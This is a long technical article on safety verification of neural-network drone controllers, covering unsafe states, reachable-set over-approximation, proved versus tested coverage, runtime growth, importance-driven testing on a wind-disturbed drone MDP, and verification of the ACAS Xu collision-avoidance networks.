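# Safety verification of learned drone controllers: unsafe states, state-space coverage and runtime

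## Drone controllers, unsafe states and what a verifier proves

Safety verification of a learned drone controller means proving that a drone flown by a neural network will stay out of danger when it starts from any of a stated set of situations, or finding the situations from which it will not. The *controller*, or policy, is a function that turns the drone's *state* into a command. The state is the list of numbers that describes the drone at one moment, such as its position, speed and tilt. The *state space* is the set of all states that the model of the drone allows. Each command changes the drone's motion and therefore its state, and the new state goes back into the controller. This cycle, called the *closed loop*, repeats many times a second.

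A network that flies a drone well in simulation may still give commands that lead to a crash from some states, and successful flights can't rule this out, however many there are. Verification tries to rule it out by calculation. How useful the result is depends on what the researchers counted as unsafe, how much of the state space got a verdict, and how long the computation ran, since a method that needs a week for a toy model is of little use for a real drone.

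### What the network takes in and puts out

Learned controllers act at different levels above the motors. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza (2022), in *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight*, compared three levels on a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Every network output four numbers. At the lowest level, these were the thrusts of the individual rotors. At the middle level, they specified the total thrust and the rates at which the body should roll, pitch and yaw, which a small conventional controller on board converted into rotor thrusts. At the highest level, they specified a velocity and a rate of turn, and a complete conventional flight-control system did the rest. The middle level handled changes in the drone's dynamics best, without losing agility. *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) describes it as a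 widely used interface that common flight controllers support.

The network in *Physics-Aware End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Control with Actuator Dynamics* (2026) outputs a thrust and three torques, which a fixed formula converts into rotor speeds. Other networks output a series of waypoints for a conventional controller to follow. Collision-avoidance networks, such as those for ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft, only give advice, such as to turn left.

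The level at which the network issues commands matters for verification because everything below the network is also part of the closed loop. A proof about a network that outputs velocity commands depends on how accurately the flight-control system is assumed to follow them. If the network commands rotor thrusts instead, the proof must include the full rotational physics. The simulator of Kaufmann and colleagues, for example, describes the drone with 17 numbers, four of them rotor speeds.

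The controller in *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reads 22 numbers at a time: the position error, the orientation (as nine entries of a rotation matrix), the linear and angular velocities, and the previous command. It keeps the last 32 readings, so 704 numbers enter the network at each step. A memory of this kind becomes part of the state, so a verifier has to account for it too.

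Most of these networks learn by trial and error for a numerical reward, which is called *reinforcement learning*. Kaufmann and colleagues flew 50 simulated drones in parallel along more than 600 reference paths, reducing the reward for every deviation and subtracting 500 for a crash. They also varied the simulated mass and inertia by up to 30% so that the network would tolerate a real drone that differed from the model. The alternative is *imitation*, in which a network learns to copy another controller. For *RAPTOR* (2025), researchers trained 1,000 teacher networks for about 31 minutes each and then spent 1.9 hours training one small student network to copy them all. Neither method guarantees safety, because a penalty discourages crashes but does not rule them out, and a student has matched its teachers only in the states that came up in training.

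### Hazards and the states that lead to them

In a simple example, a drone flies straight at a wall and can slow by at most 5 metres per second each second. Its state consists of its distance to the wall and its speed. The *hazard set* contains the states that are themselves failures, here those where the distance is zero and the drone is still moving. An *unsafe state* is one from which the controller takes the drone into the hazard set.

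A drone with speed v and maximum deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 10 metres per second, with a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s², that distance is 10 metres. If an obstacle is 8 metres ahead, no controller can prevent the crash, and the state is an *unavoidable* unsafe state. If the obstacle is 15 metres ahead, the drone has room to stop, and a crash would be the controller's fault.

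Crash statistics rarely separate the effect of the controller from that of the starting states. *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports tests in which a simulated quadrotor was released in 100 random states. It hit the ground in 4% of flights under the learned controller and 71% under a conventional linear one. But recovery was impossible from some starting states, such as upside down at full downward speed, so the 4% depends on both the network and the choice of starting states.

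Where chance enters, through wind or through a controller that picks its actions at random, safety becomes a matter of degree. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, fix a set of failure states, a number of steps k and a tolerated probability p, and then require for every starting state s:

Pr(the drone enters a failure state within k steps of s) ≤ p

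They state this for any controlled system, which here is the drone. The probability is computed recursively. It is 1 in a failure state and 0 if the steps run out first. Otherwise, it is the average of the same probability over the possible next states, with one step fewer remaining and each state weighted by how likely it is to come next. The number of steps, k, is the *horizon*, and a guarantee for 20 steps does not cover the twenty-first. Papers often call the failure states themselves "unsafe", so readers have to check which set a percentage of unsafe states refers to.

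### One command or the whole flight

The easiest requirement to check concerns a single output of the network. For example, the network might be required to command full braking whenever the drone is within 5 metres of the wall and moving towards it. A verifier can check this over all the relevant inputs without a model of how the drone moves.

Suppose a network passes verification by braking fully within 5 metres of the wall and not at all farther away. At 6 metres per second, the drone stops after braking for 3.6 metres. At 10 metres per second, it loses only half its kinetic energy in the last 5 metres and hits the wall at about 7 metres per second, even though every command met the requirement. A network can also break the requirement without endangering anything, for example by letting the drone creep along at half a metre per second, 4 metres from the wall.

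Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call the two kinds of check step-wise and multi-step. They warn that a network may be robust at each separate step and still fail over a long flight, because small errors compound. Step-wise tools are nonetheless more mature, since they need no model of the environment. Only three entries in the survey's table of methods cover more than one step, and Marzari et al. note that multi-step verification still lacks standard benchmarks. Someone who claims to have "verified" a flight network may therefore have done only step-wise checks.

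### Reachable sets and false alarms

Even a narrow range of starting speeds allows infinitely many flights, so a verifier for the closed loop computes with whole sets of states. The *reachable set* at a given time contains every state that the closed loop can be in at that time, from a given set of starting states. Its exact shape is usually too complicated to compute, so verifiers use an *over-approximation*, a simpler shape, often a box, that contains the whole reachable set and may also contain states that never occur. If the box stays clear of the hazard set at every step, every flight from the starting set is safe. If the box touches the hazard set, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only states that never occur.

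The example of the drone and the wall also shows how a false alarm arises. Suppose a better network decides every 0.2 seconds and brakes fully once the distance falls below the stopping distance plus 2.5 metres. At speeds up to 10 metres per second the drone travels at most 2 metres between decisions, which leaves half a metre to spare. The verifier checks states in small boxes called *cells*, and one cell covers distances from 11 to 12 metres and speeds from 8 to 10 metres per second. The network brakes in the fast part of this cell and coasts in the slow part. A simple verifier retains only that the command lies somewhere between no braking and full braking, so it must allow for a drone at 11 metres and 10 metres per second that does not brake. One decision later this imaginary drone is 9 metres from the wall and needs 10 to stop, which never happens in a real flight from the cell. Smaller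 cells would separate the fast states from the slow ones and remove the alarm, but the verifier would have more cells to check.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied this kind of reasoning to a light aircraft that steers itself along a runway. They divided the sideways positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, bounded the steering commands possible in each, and worked out which cells the aircraft might enter next. A cell off the runway gets the value 1. Any other cell c gets

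F(c) = the largest F(c′) among the cells c′ that may follow c

so that a single doubtful successor is enough to make a cell doubtful. The value 0 guarantees that the aircraft stays on the runway. For the value 1 the authors' word is "inconclusive". On the runway itself the inconclusive cells lie near the edges, with the nose pointing outwards, and the authors think it likely that the aircraft has no time to turn back from there. The calculation does not establish that.

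The same caution applies to probabilities. Bacci and Parker's over-approximation gives an upper bound on the chance of failure, so if the bound is 3% and the limit is 1%, the true chance could be above or below the limit.

A state that a verifier has not proved safe may still be safe. In a car-braking problem that closely resembles the drone and the wall, a car brakes for an obstacle that it detects by camera. The state space is a grid of 10,000 cells, with distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second. An earlier verifier had left 3,868 of these cells without a verdict. For the greyscale version of the problem, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, resolved them all and found that all but one were safe. They worked backwards as well as forwards. They over-approximated the set of states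 from which the closed loop can reach the hazard set, and showed that the forward set, propagated part of the way, did not intersect it. This decided 3,774 of the 6,536 cells that they proved safe.

### Verdicts, coverage and the question behind them

A cell can thus end up *safe*, *unsafe* or *undetermined*. Calling a cell unsafe requires its own evidence, usually *falsification*, which means finding one concrete flight that breaks the requirement. Akinwande and colleagues mark a whole cell as falsified once they find such a flight, although some states in it may be safe. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls a cell violating only if every state in it fails. A cell with both safe and unsafe states is therefore unsafe by the first convention and undetermined by the second, so percentages from the two papers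 are not directly comparable.

Geng and colleagues also explain why cells stay undetermined. "Mixed" cells hold both safe and failing states, and only a cut along the boundary between the two will help. In "loose" cells, all the states behave alike, but the over-approximation is too wide to show it. The researchers chose cuts to suit these two causes and tested them on a four-variable problem of balancing a pole on a cart. The undetermined share fell to 8.18%, against 21.88% when they halved every dimension within the same time limit.

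An unsafe verdict does not by itself show that the controller is at fault either. In the car problem, 3,464 cells, or 35%, were falsified. The car's greatest deceleration in the model is 7.93 metres per second squared, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. If a collision means distance zero, a simple calculation gives roughly 32% of the grid where no braking could have prevented one, so nearly all the failures were unavoidable.

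*Proved coverage* is the share of the chosen states for which a safety proof exists. *Tested coverage* is the share of states or cells that tests or recorded data have visited. It can reach 100% of the cells while proved coverage is zero, because one safe flight from a cell does not prove that the neighbouring states are safe. Katz and colleagues simulated their aircraft from nine starting positions before they attempted any proof. It stayed on the runway every time, and they noted that this supported their hypothesis but did not guarantee it. Proofs and tests can also be combined. In *ScenicProver* (2025), a drone flies along a wall in wind. Machine-checked proofs cover the controller and the filter that combines its position sensors, and simulated flights provide evidence for conditions outside the sensors' ratings.

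Verifiers can address three different questions. The first is whether any failure exists, and one counterexample is enough to show that it does. The second, which is harder, is how many failing states there are, or what share of the state space they fill. The third is where the failures occur. Marzari and colleagues treat this as an emerging branch of the field and phrase the question as "where in state space does the policy systematically fail?" A map of these regions is often the most useful result for engineers, because they can retrain the network there or hand control to a backup.

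Verification also takes a lot of computation. Even the yes-or-no question about a single output is NP-hard, so no known method avoids an exponential running time in the worst case. Exact enumeration of the failing inputs is #P-hard, which is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. On a network for vertical collision avoidance, the survey reports that the exact map took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method found 90.8% of the failing region in 12.8 seconds, and a probabilistic one found 90.5% in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%. These figures concern single outputs, and the survey uses "coverage" for the share of the failing region that a method found, not the share of the state space that is safe.

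### How the number of cells grows

The main obstacle to full coverage is the number of cells to check. If a verifier divides each of n axes into k pieces, it has kⁿ cells. With 10 pieces per axis and one millisecond per cell, the times are as follows.

| State variables | Cells | Time at 1 millisecond a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.1 seconds |
| 4 | 10,000 | 10 seconds |
| 6 | 1 million | about 17 minutes |
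| 8 | 100 million | about 28 hours |
| 10 | 10 billion | about 116 days |
| 12 | 1 trillion | about 32 years |

A quadrotor's state usually has 12 dimensions, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate. Dividing each dimension into 10 pieces gives 10¹² cells, which one processor would need about 32 years to check at one millisecond per cell. A thousand processors would need 12 days. But 10 pieces per dimension is coarse, and using 20 would multiply the work by 2¹², or 4,096.

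Good verifiers avoid the uniform grid. They start with large cells and split only those that stay undetermined, or they follow the reachable set from one small starting region and skip the rest of the space. However, a millisecond per cell is optimistic. The Akinwande car problem has only two state variables and took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, an average of about six minutes per cell. The first 80% of the cells took 160 of those hours, and the remaining 20% took about 880.

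Part of that computing time comes from modelling the camera. Verifying a controller that flies from images requires a model that turns each state into the image the network would receive, because a grid over the pixels would have too many cells to check. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) studied an aircraft landing from images of 16 by 16 pixels. They wrote the geometry of the lens as a second neural network with hand-set weights and joined it to the controller, which had learned by imitation. They used 16³ = 4,096 cells and needed an average of 76 seconds for each cell they timed, plus 2,000 to 7,000 seconds for each version of a simplified model of the aircraft's motion.

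Newer work trains the camera model on images instead. With colour images, Akinwande and colleagues have so far resolved just over 80% of the car's state space. This took 550 hours and used a simpler image-reading network than the original benchmark's. For drones, *VISION-SLS* (2026) reports that a ten-variable quadrotor model avoided obstacles in every trial using colour images from an onboard camera, but its method designs a safe controller rather than verifying an existing one. A proof that relies on a camera model holds only as far as the model matches the camera, and for the car that match has been measured only on simulated images.

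## A drone in wind with 25,517 states

A drone with a finite number of states and a controller that picks from a fixed set of actions is much easier to verify than one that flies from camera images, because a verifier can compute the risk of a crash from every state. This requires a model called a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which gives the possible next states and their probabilities for each state and action.

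Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) tested drone controllers on such a model in *Test Where Decisions Matter*. The drone has to fly past buildings to a goal while the wind pushes it about. The probability that it hits no building and stays within the map must be at least 0.95. Their method, *importance-driven testing*, first looks up the controller's decisions in the states where a bad decision would do the most damage. It often reaches a verdict on the remaining states without looking up the decisions there. They presented the method at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in December 2024.

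### Where the drone and its controllers come from

Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*, built the drone model. Its state has six variables, a position and a velocity in each of three directions. For one direction, with position p, velocity v and a command u between −4 and 4, a time step works as follows:

p′ = p + v + u/2 + a random push from the wind

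v′ = v + u + a random push from the wind

The model has no tilt and no rotors. The pushes come from a simulation of turbulent gusts.

Badings and colleagues cut the six-dimensional space into 25,515 boxes. Each box is one state of the MDP, and one further state stands for everything outside the map. (Pranger and colleagues count 25,517 states, one more.) In each action, the drone aims for the centre of a particular box. The action is available only if the drone could reach that centre in still air from every point of its current box, within the limits on its commands. There are 1,228,749 pairs of a state and an available action, or about 48 actions per state. Because of the wind, the drone may miss the box it aimed for and end up in a neighbouring one, so each action has several possible outcomes, called *transitions*.

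The researchers estimated the transition probabilities by drawing between 25 and 12,800 samples of the wind and counting how often the drone would end up in each state. Estimates from few samples can be inaccurate, so they gave each transition a range of probabilities that contains the true value with a chosen level of confidence. The software PRISM then computed the policy with the highest guaranteed probability of reaching the goal within 64 time steps without a collision. This policy takes a short, narrow passage between the buildings in weak wind and a longer route in strong wind.

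The resulting controller is a table of actions, produced without a neural network or training. Pranger and colleagues confirm in the checklist at the end of their paper that they computed the drone policies with this group's source code. Importance-driven testing works the same way on a table as on a network, because it requires only one action per state, but the difference affects what the drone results can show about learned controllers.

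### Two estimates for every state

The algorithm starts with the MDP and no information about the policy. For each state s and number of remaining steps n, it computes the highest and lowest probabilities of staying safe under any policy, called the optimistic estimate e_opt(s, n) and the pessimistic estimate e_pes(s, n). The controller's true probability of staying safe lies between them.

The calculation works backwards, like the recursion of Bacci and Parker. For a single action a, the optimistic value is

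e_opt(s, a, n) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · e_opt(s′, n − 1)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and P is the probability of each. The optimistic estimate for s is the largest of these values over the available actions. For the pessimistic estimate, the software takes the smallest value at every step instead. Pranger and colleagues set no limit on n for the drone, so the verdicts cover flights of any length.

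The two estimates sort the states:

- If e_pes(s) ≥ 0.95, the state is safe.
- If e_opt(s) < 0.95, the state is failing, which means unsafe.
- Otherwise, it is undetermined.

Some states can be classified as unsafe or safe without examining the policy. An unavoidable unsafe state is one where even the best possible policy falls short of 0.95. A state is safe under any policy if even the worst choices keep the risk within 5%.

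For the rest, the algorithm ranks the states by how much depends on the next decision:

rank(s, n) = the largest difference e_opt(s, a, n) − e_opt(s, a′, n) between any two actions a and a′

Then it looks up the policy's action in the m highest-ranked states, with m = 500 for the drone, and deletes the other actions from those states of the MDP. Fewer policies are now compatible with the model, so the optimistic estimates can only fall and the pessimistic ones can only rise. The algorithm recomputes both, sorts and ranks the states again, and looks up the next 500.

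The algorithm stops when the two estimates differ by less than 0.05 in every state, or when the tester's budget runs out. In principle this can leave a state undetermined, for example one with estimates of 0.94 and 0.97, but on the drone task every state got a verdict. Pranger and colleagues prove that the algorithm terminates by showing that, if it never stopped early, each state would end up with a single action and the two estimates would coincide. They call their choice of tests optimal because it always picks the states they rank as most critical for safety, but they do not prove that it uses the fewest possible lookups.

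### One round by hand

A small invented MDP shows how few lookups may be enough. It has five states: open air (A), the mouth of a gap between two buildings (B), the approach to the goal (C), the goal and a crash. Reaching the goal ends the flight safely. The last two columns give the highest and lowest probability of staying safe after each action, before anyone has looked at the policy.

| State | Action | What happens | Best | Worst |
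|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wide route | to C | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| A | short route | to B (0.5) or C (0.5) | 0.99 | 0.885 |
| B | through the gap | goal (0.80) or crash (0.20) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | climb over | to C | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| C | straight in | goal (0.99) or crash (0.01) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| C | in a curve | goal (0.97) or crash (0.03) | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The short route from A, for example, has a worst value of 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.97 = 0.885.

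C immediately counts as safe, because even its worse action keeps the drone safe with probability 0.97. A has estimates of 0.99 and 0.885, and B has estimates of 0.99 and 0.80, so both are undetermined. B ranks first with 0.99 − 0.80 = 0.19, followed by C with 0.02. A ranks last with 0, because both of its actions still allow a 0.99 probability of staying safe if everything afterwards goes well.

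Suppose the tester looks up one state per round, in this case B. If the policy climbs over the buildings in B, the tester deletes the flight through the gap. The worst value for B rises to 0.97, and so does the worst value for A, because the short route no longer leads into danger. One lookup is therefore enough to show that all three flying states are safe.

If the policy flies through the gap, both estimates for B drop to 0.80 and B fails. This failure is avoidable, because climbing would have met the requirement. The best value of the short route from A falls to 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.895, so A's rank becomes 0.99 − 0.895 = 0.095 and A comes next. A also fails if the policy takes the short route, but is safe if it takes the wide one. On larger models this repeats many times, and the failing region grows backwards from the hazard, one ring of states at a time, until it reaches states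 where the policy makes a safe choice.

### Verdicts at five noise levels

Pranger and colleagues set the wind strength parameter to five values between 0.1 and 1.0, with a separately computed policy for each. They ran the algorithm using the ranking to choose which states to look up and, for comparison, choosing them at random. Both versions produced a verdict for every state in the model.

| Noise level | Avoidable unsafe states | Time with ranking (seconds) | Time without ranking (seconds) | Speed-up from ranking |
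|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 269 | 1,793 | 6.7 times |
| 0.25 | 0 | 320 | 2,227 | 7.0 times |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1,264 | 2,570 | 2.0 times |
| 0.75 | 15 | 1,383 | 2,844 | 2.1 times |
| 1.0 | 775 | 2,422 | 4,016 | 1.7 times |

At noise levels up to 0.5, the policies were safe in every state where a safe policy was possible. At 0.75, there were 15 states from which the drone ran too high a risk even though a safer choice existed. At 1.0, there were 775 such states, about 3% of the state space. Pranger and colleagues separately count the states that were unsafe whatever the controller did.

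They remark that they found these violations even though the policies had been designed to be safe. But Badings and colleagues used PRISM to maximise the probability of reaching the goal in time without a crash, whereas the test checks only for crashes and leaving the map. In a strong wind these aims can conflict. A policy may run a 10% risk of collision because waiting in open air would mean missing the deadline, and the test then counts that state as an avoidable failure. This may explain some of the 775 states, although the published results don't show how many.

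### Failed tests are not unsafe states

Pranger and colleagues also tried random testing, releasing the drone in random states and letting it fly for at most three steps. With a budget of 50,000 lookups, this produced an average of 613 failed tests at noise 0.75 and 1,120 at noise 1.0. These counts are higher than the 15 and 775 avoidable unsafe states, but they don't show that random testing found more problems, because they count failed tests rather than avoidable unsafe states.

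A failed test is a single flight that ended in a violation. An unsafe state is one from which the probability of a violation exceeds 5%. Several failed tests can start from the same state, and some can start from states where failure was unavoidable. Failed tests can also start from safe states, because the requirement allows a violation probability of up to 5%.

At three lookups per test, 50,000 lookups allow about 16,700 tests. A policy with a failure risk of just under 5% from every state would meet the requirement everywhere, but could still fail over 800 of those tests. The 613 failures at noise 0.75 are therefore compatible with a policy that has no unsafe states. The 1,120 failures at noise 1.0 exceed that number and suggest that unsafe states exist, but they don't establish how many there are or whether a better controller could have avoided them.

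Short tests also miss failures that take longer than three steps to develop. With about 16,700 random starts across 25,517 states, the tests would start from only about half of the states. The great advantage of random testing is that it needs only a simulator, not a list of probabilities.

### Why stronger wind takes longer

The runtime rises ninefold from the weakest wind to the strongest, while the number of states stays the same. All runs used a single worker on a machine with an Intel i5 laptop processor and 16 GB of memory.

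One plausible reason is the number of transitions. In still air, an action would lead to one box. Gusts spread the outcomes over several boxes, and the stronger the gusts, the more boxes the software has to include in every average. Figures from Badings and colleagues support part of this explanation. When they increased the number of wind samples from 25 to 12,800, the samples included rarer gusts, and the number of transitions rose 2.5-fold, from 9.5 to 24.0 million. States and actions stayed the same. PRISM took 2.4 times as long to compute a policy, 95 seconds instead of 39.

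Memory can run out for the same reason. Badings and colleagues used 158,125 boxes for a satellite-docking problem, also with six variables. Their model had 339 million transitions with 3,200 noise samples and 560 million with 20,000. The computation for the larger model did not fit into 64 GB until they merged states with similar probabilities of success.

However, Badings and colleagues measured all the drone figures in strong turbulence and varied only the number of samples. They don't report transition counts for different noise levels, so the figures make the explanation plausible but don't prove it.

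The runtimes also suggest that added transitions explain only part of the slowdown. At each noise level, the versions with and without ranking worked on the same MDP, so a larger model should slow down each round by a similar factor in both. Between noise 0.25 and 0.5, the runtime rose by 15% without ranking but nearly quadrupled with it. More transitions can hardly account for that difference, so the ranked version must have needed more rounds, or more work per round of a kind that the unranked version was already doing.

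A likely explanation is that more decisions matter in a strong wind. If the drone nearly always lands where it aims, only the states next to a building have seriously risky actions, and fixing the policy's choices there removes the hazard for all the states behind them. With strong gusts, an action aimed two boxes away from a wall may still hit it, so the tester has to look up many more states and ranking saves less. If the unranked version looked up nearly all the states at every noise level, as it did on a smaller task, its 2.2-fold increase is roughly the extra time due to the larger model. The remaining factor of four would then come from the extra lookups and the recalculations that follow them.

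In one run with ranking that Pranger and colleagues break down, looking up the policy took only 0.02 of the 269.8 seconds, and computing the estimates took 73.7. (The text gives the noise for this run as 0.25, but the table of runtimes gives 0.1.) They do not itemise the other 196 seconds, which presumably went into ranking the states and rebuilding the model in each round. Handling a model of this size is itself slow. Badings and colleagues needed between 29 and 70 seconds just to write theirs to a file.

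### From 196 states to 2.2 million

Pranger and colleagues also applied the method to other tasks, two of which concern safety, as the drone task does. In the smallest task, an agent has to cross a 7 × 7 grid without slipping into lava. The agent can face in four directions, so there are 196 states. In the largest, a trained network plays the Atari game *Skiing* and has to avoid trees and poles.

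| Task | States | Controller | Required probability | Horizon | Time with ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava grid | 196 | network | 1.0 | unlimited | 12 seconds |
| Drone | 25,517 | table | 0.95 | unlimited | 269 to 2,422 seconds |
| *Skiing* | about 2.2 million | network | 1.0 | 200 steps | 127 minutes |

For a network trained from one fixed starting position, 33 lookups were enough to classify all 196 states of the lava grid, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. A second network, trained from random starting positions, was shown after one round to be safe in every state where safety was possible.

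The rows of the table differ in too many ways to show how runtime grows with the number of states. The tasks have different actions, horizons and amounts of chance, and the number of states looked up per round was 10 on the grid and 500 for the drone. On the drone task alone, runtime varies ninefold with wind strength, although the number of states is fixed. *Skiing* has 86 times as many states as the drone task, and its runtime is 28 times the drone's in the weakest wind but only 3 times the drone's in the strongest. A controlled test would divide the same drone's state space into finer and finer boxes and keep everything else the same.

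A realistic drone also has three tilt angles and three rotation rates. Dividing each of these six variables into only five intervals would increase the number of states from 25,517 to about 400 million.

### Testing a fifth of each cluster

For *Skiing*, Pranger and colleagues also tried a version of the method that needs fewer test runs. They grouped the states with a rank above 0.8 by similarity into clusters, with average sizes from 25 to 150 states. In each cluster, they picked 20% of the states at random and let the network play from there. They marked the whole cluster as unsafe if any of these runs failed, and as safe otherwise. In later rounds, they also treated the failed clusters as hazards.

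Grouping the states into clusters of 25 on average reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five. The total time fell only from 127 to 86 minutes. The test runs took 8.5 minutes instead of 35.9, but computing the estimates still took 40 minutes, compared with 59 before. Larger clusters needed more tests than small ones because one failure marks more states as unsafe, and the algorithm then has to examine all the states around them.

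Clustering removes the guarantee. In the basic version, a "safe" verdict is proved for the model. With clusters, it means only that the tested fifth of a group passed and the rest are probably similar. If one state in a cluster of 25 is unsafe and the tester picks five, the chance of missing it is 80%. Even with five unsafe states among the 25, the tester misses all of them 29% of the time. The opposite error also occurs, since a failed cluster may consist mostly of safe states. Pranger and colleagues acknowledge both effects. The resulting map shows engineers where to look for trouble, but it has no *proved coverage* in the clustered states.

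### What the drone results mean for a neural network

The drone task therefore shows that importance-driven testing can classify 25,517 states as safe or unsafe on modest hardware. It provides very little evidence about how often a trained network would fail in the same streets. PRISM computed the policies using every transition of a model like the one used for testing, so their good performance in weak wind is unsurprising. A network that learned from crashes and rewards could be unsafe in any part of the state space, as the 51 unsafe states on the lava grid suggest.

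Replacing the table with a network would add little to the runtime. On the grid, 33 lookups took 0.11 seconds, about 3 milliseconds each. At that rate, querying a network in all 25,517 drone states would take about 85 seconds.

The proof is harder to carry over to a network. The table has one action for each box, so one lookup gives the action for the whole box. A network takes the exact position and velocity as input, so it may steer left in one corner of a box and right in another. Checking its output only at the centre would miss this. The tester would have to restrict the network to one action per box, or use the methods of the previous section to bound its output over the whole box.

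A network may also issue commands that the MDP does not contain. Badings and colleagues show that the underlying equations of motion allow everything the drone does in their model, and they point out that the equations also allow movements the model leaves out. This is harmless for their own controller, which only uses actions from the MDP. A learned controller that outputs arbitrary accelerations can make movements that the model leaves out, and verification results from the MDP don't cover them.

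The probabilities are another weak point for both tables and networks. Importance-driven testing, as Pranger and colleagues define it, uses an MDP with one exact probability per transition, whereas Badings and colleagues used ranges. Badings and colleagues compared the two approaches in strong turbulence, flying each controller 10,000 times in simulation. The model with single estimates predicted much higher probabilities of success than the simulated drone achieved, while the guarantees computed with ranges held. Pranger and colleagues refer readers to the earlier paper for the environment but don't explain how they converted its ranges to single numbers. If they used plain estimates from a limited sample, a state with a computed safety of 0.96 might have a true safety below 0.95.

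The method also requires a policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Many reinforcement-learning policies choose actions partly at random, and Pranger and colleagues left these for future work.

### Work since 2024

They also planned to learn the MDP while training the policy, so that nobody has to write it beforehand. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents such an approach. The learned MDP serves as a *shield*, which blocks actions that past experience has shown to be too risky, and PRISM computes how safe the final policy is. Updating the model and the shield took the most computation. Cautious probability estimates did not always lead to safer policies, for example in an aircraft task.

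A shield that stays in place after training can protect a drone from bad decisions that no test has found. The review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem, Pranger and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off as in the drone task: the model provides formal guarantees but scales less well than learning.

Others have applied model checking to policies that are neural networks. In *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker check whether a network behaves safely, then analyse which of its neurons are active together to find out how it makes safe decisions. *COOL-MC* (2026) is about verifying and explaining policies that manage blood platelet stocks.

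Researchers have also continued to develop testing methods that do not produce a full set of verdicts. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that aims to find a first failure quickly and to produce varied test cases. On four benchmarks, it took less than half the effort of random testing. Pranger and colleagues had objected that passing the tests of earlier search-based methods gives no assurance of safety, because those methods have no proper notion of coverage.

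Tappler, who co-authored the work on importance-driven testing, has since worked on a way to find weaknesses in policies through simple rules. *Testing and Improving RL Policies via Rule Learning* (Lopez-Miguel, Tappler and Bartocci, 2026) extracts rules from a trained agent's behaviour, such as "go south if there is food to the south". One would expect the same to hold for east and west, so the researchers generalise the rule and test the policy against it.

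## ACAS Xu: collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones and other unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it advises the drone either to stay on course or to turn away from another aircraft, called the *intruder*. Its designers computed the advice in advance and stored it in tables, but the tables are too large for the memory of many aircraft. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to replace the tables, and these networks have become a standard test case for verification.

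### Seven inputs and five advisories

Seven inputs describe an encounter: the distance to the intruder, the direction in which it lies, its heading relative to the drone's, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. There are five possible advisories. "Clear of conflict" means that the drone need not turn. The other four are weak turns to the left or right, at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong turns at 3 degrees per second. (The full system can also advise a climb or descent, but these networks only deal with turns.)

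The tables come from a Markov decision process, like the policies for the drone in wind. They hold a score for every advisory in every listed situation, and the system issues the advisory with the best score. The tables take up over 2 gigabytes, according to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that networks trained to reproduce the scores performed as well as the tables in simulation. Most verification work uses a version with 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers, and together they take up less than 3 megabytes.

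The networks learned to imitate the tables, so they match them only approximately. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, measured the match for HorizontalCAS, an open-source system modelled on an early version of ACAS Xu. Its networks gave the same advisory as the table 97.9% of the time. The disagreements in the other 2.1% may be harmless, or may include a turn towards the intruder.

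The hazard is a *near mid-air collision*, which Julian and Kochenderfer define as a separation of less than 500 feet (about 150 metres) horizontally and less than 100 feet (30 metres) vertically. The two main studies of ACAS Xu simplify the vertical part. One puts both aircraft at the same altitude and uses a 500-foot-radius circle around the drone. The other counts a near mid-air collision when the horizontal distance is below 500 feet and the time until loss of vertical separation is zero.

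### What the first proofs left open

Reluplex was the first tool that could check networks of this size, about ten times larger than earlier tools could handle. Each hidden unit passes on a positive value unchanged and replaces a negative value with zero. If the case for each unit were fixed, the network would reduce to linear equations, and it would be easy to search for an input that violates a property. But 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases. Reluplex starts without fixing any cases and repairs values that break a unit's rule. It tries both cases separately only for units it has repaired five times. After it had split about a tenth of the units, the bounds on the values often determined the case for all the others.

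Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked ten properties. Two require that the advisory is never "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, under specified conditions. Both held on all 42 networks tested, after 7.8 and 3.5 hours of computation. Another property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower than the drone. It held on 41 networks after a total of four and a half days, and the solver ran out of time on the other four. One property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers judged this acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

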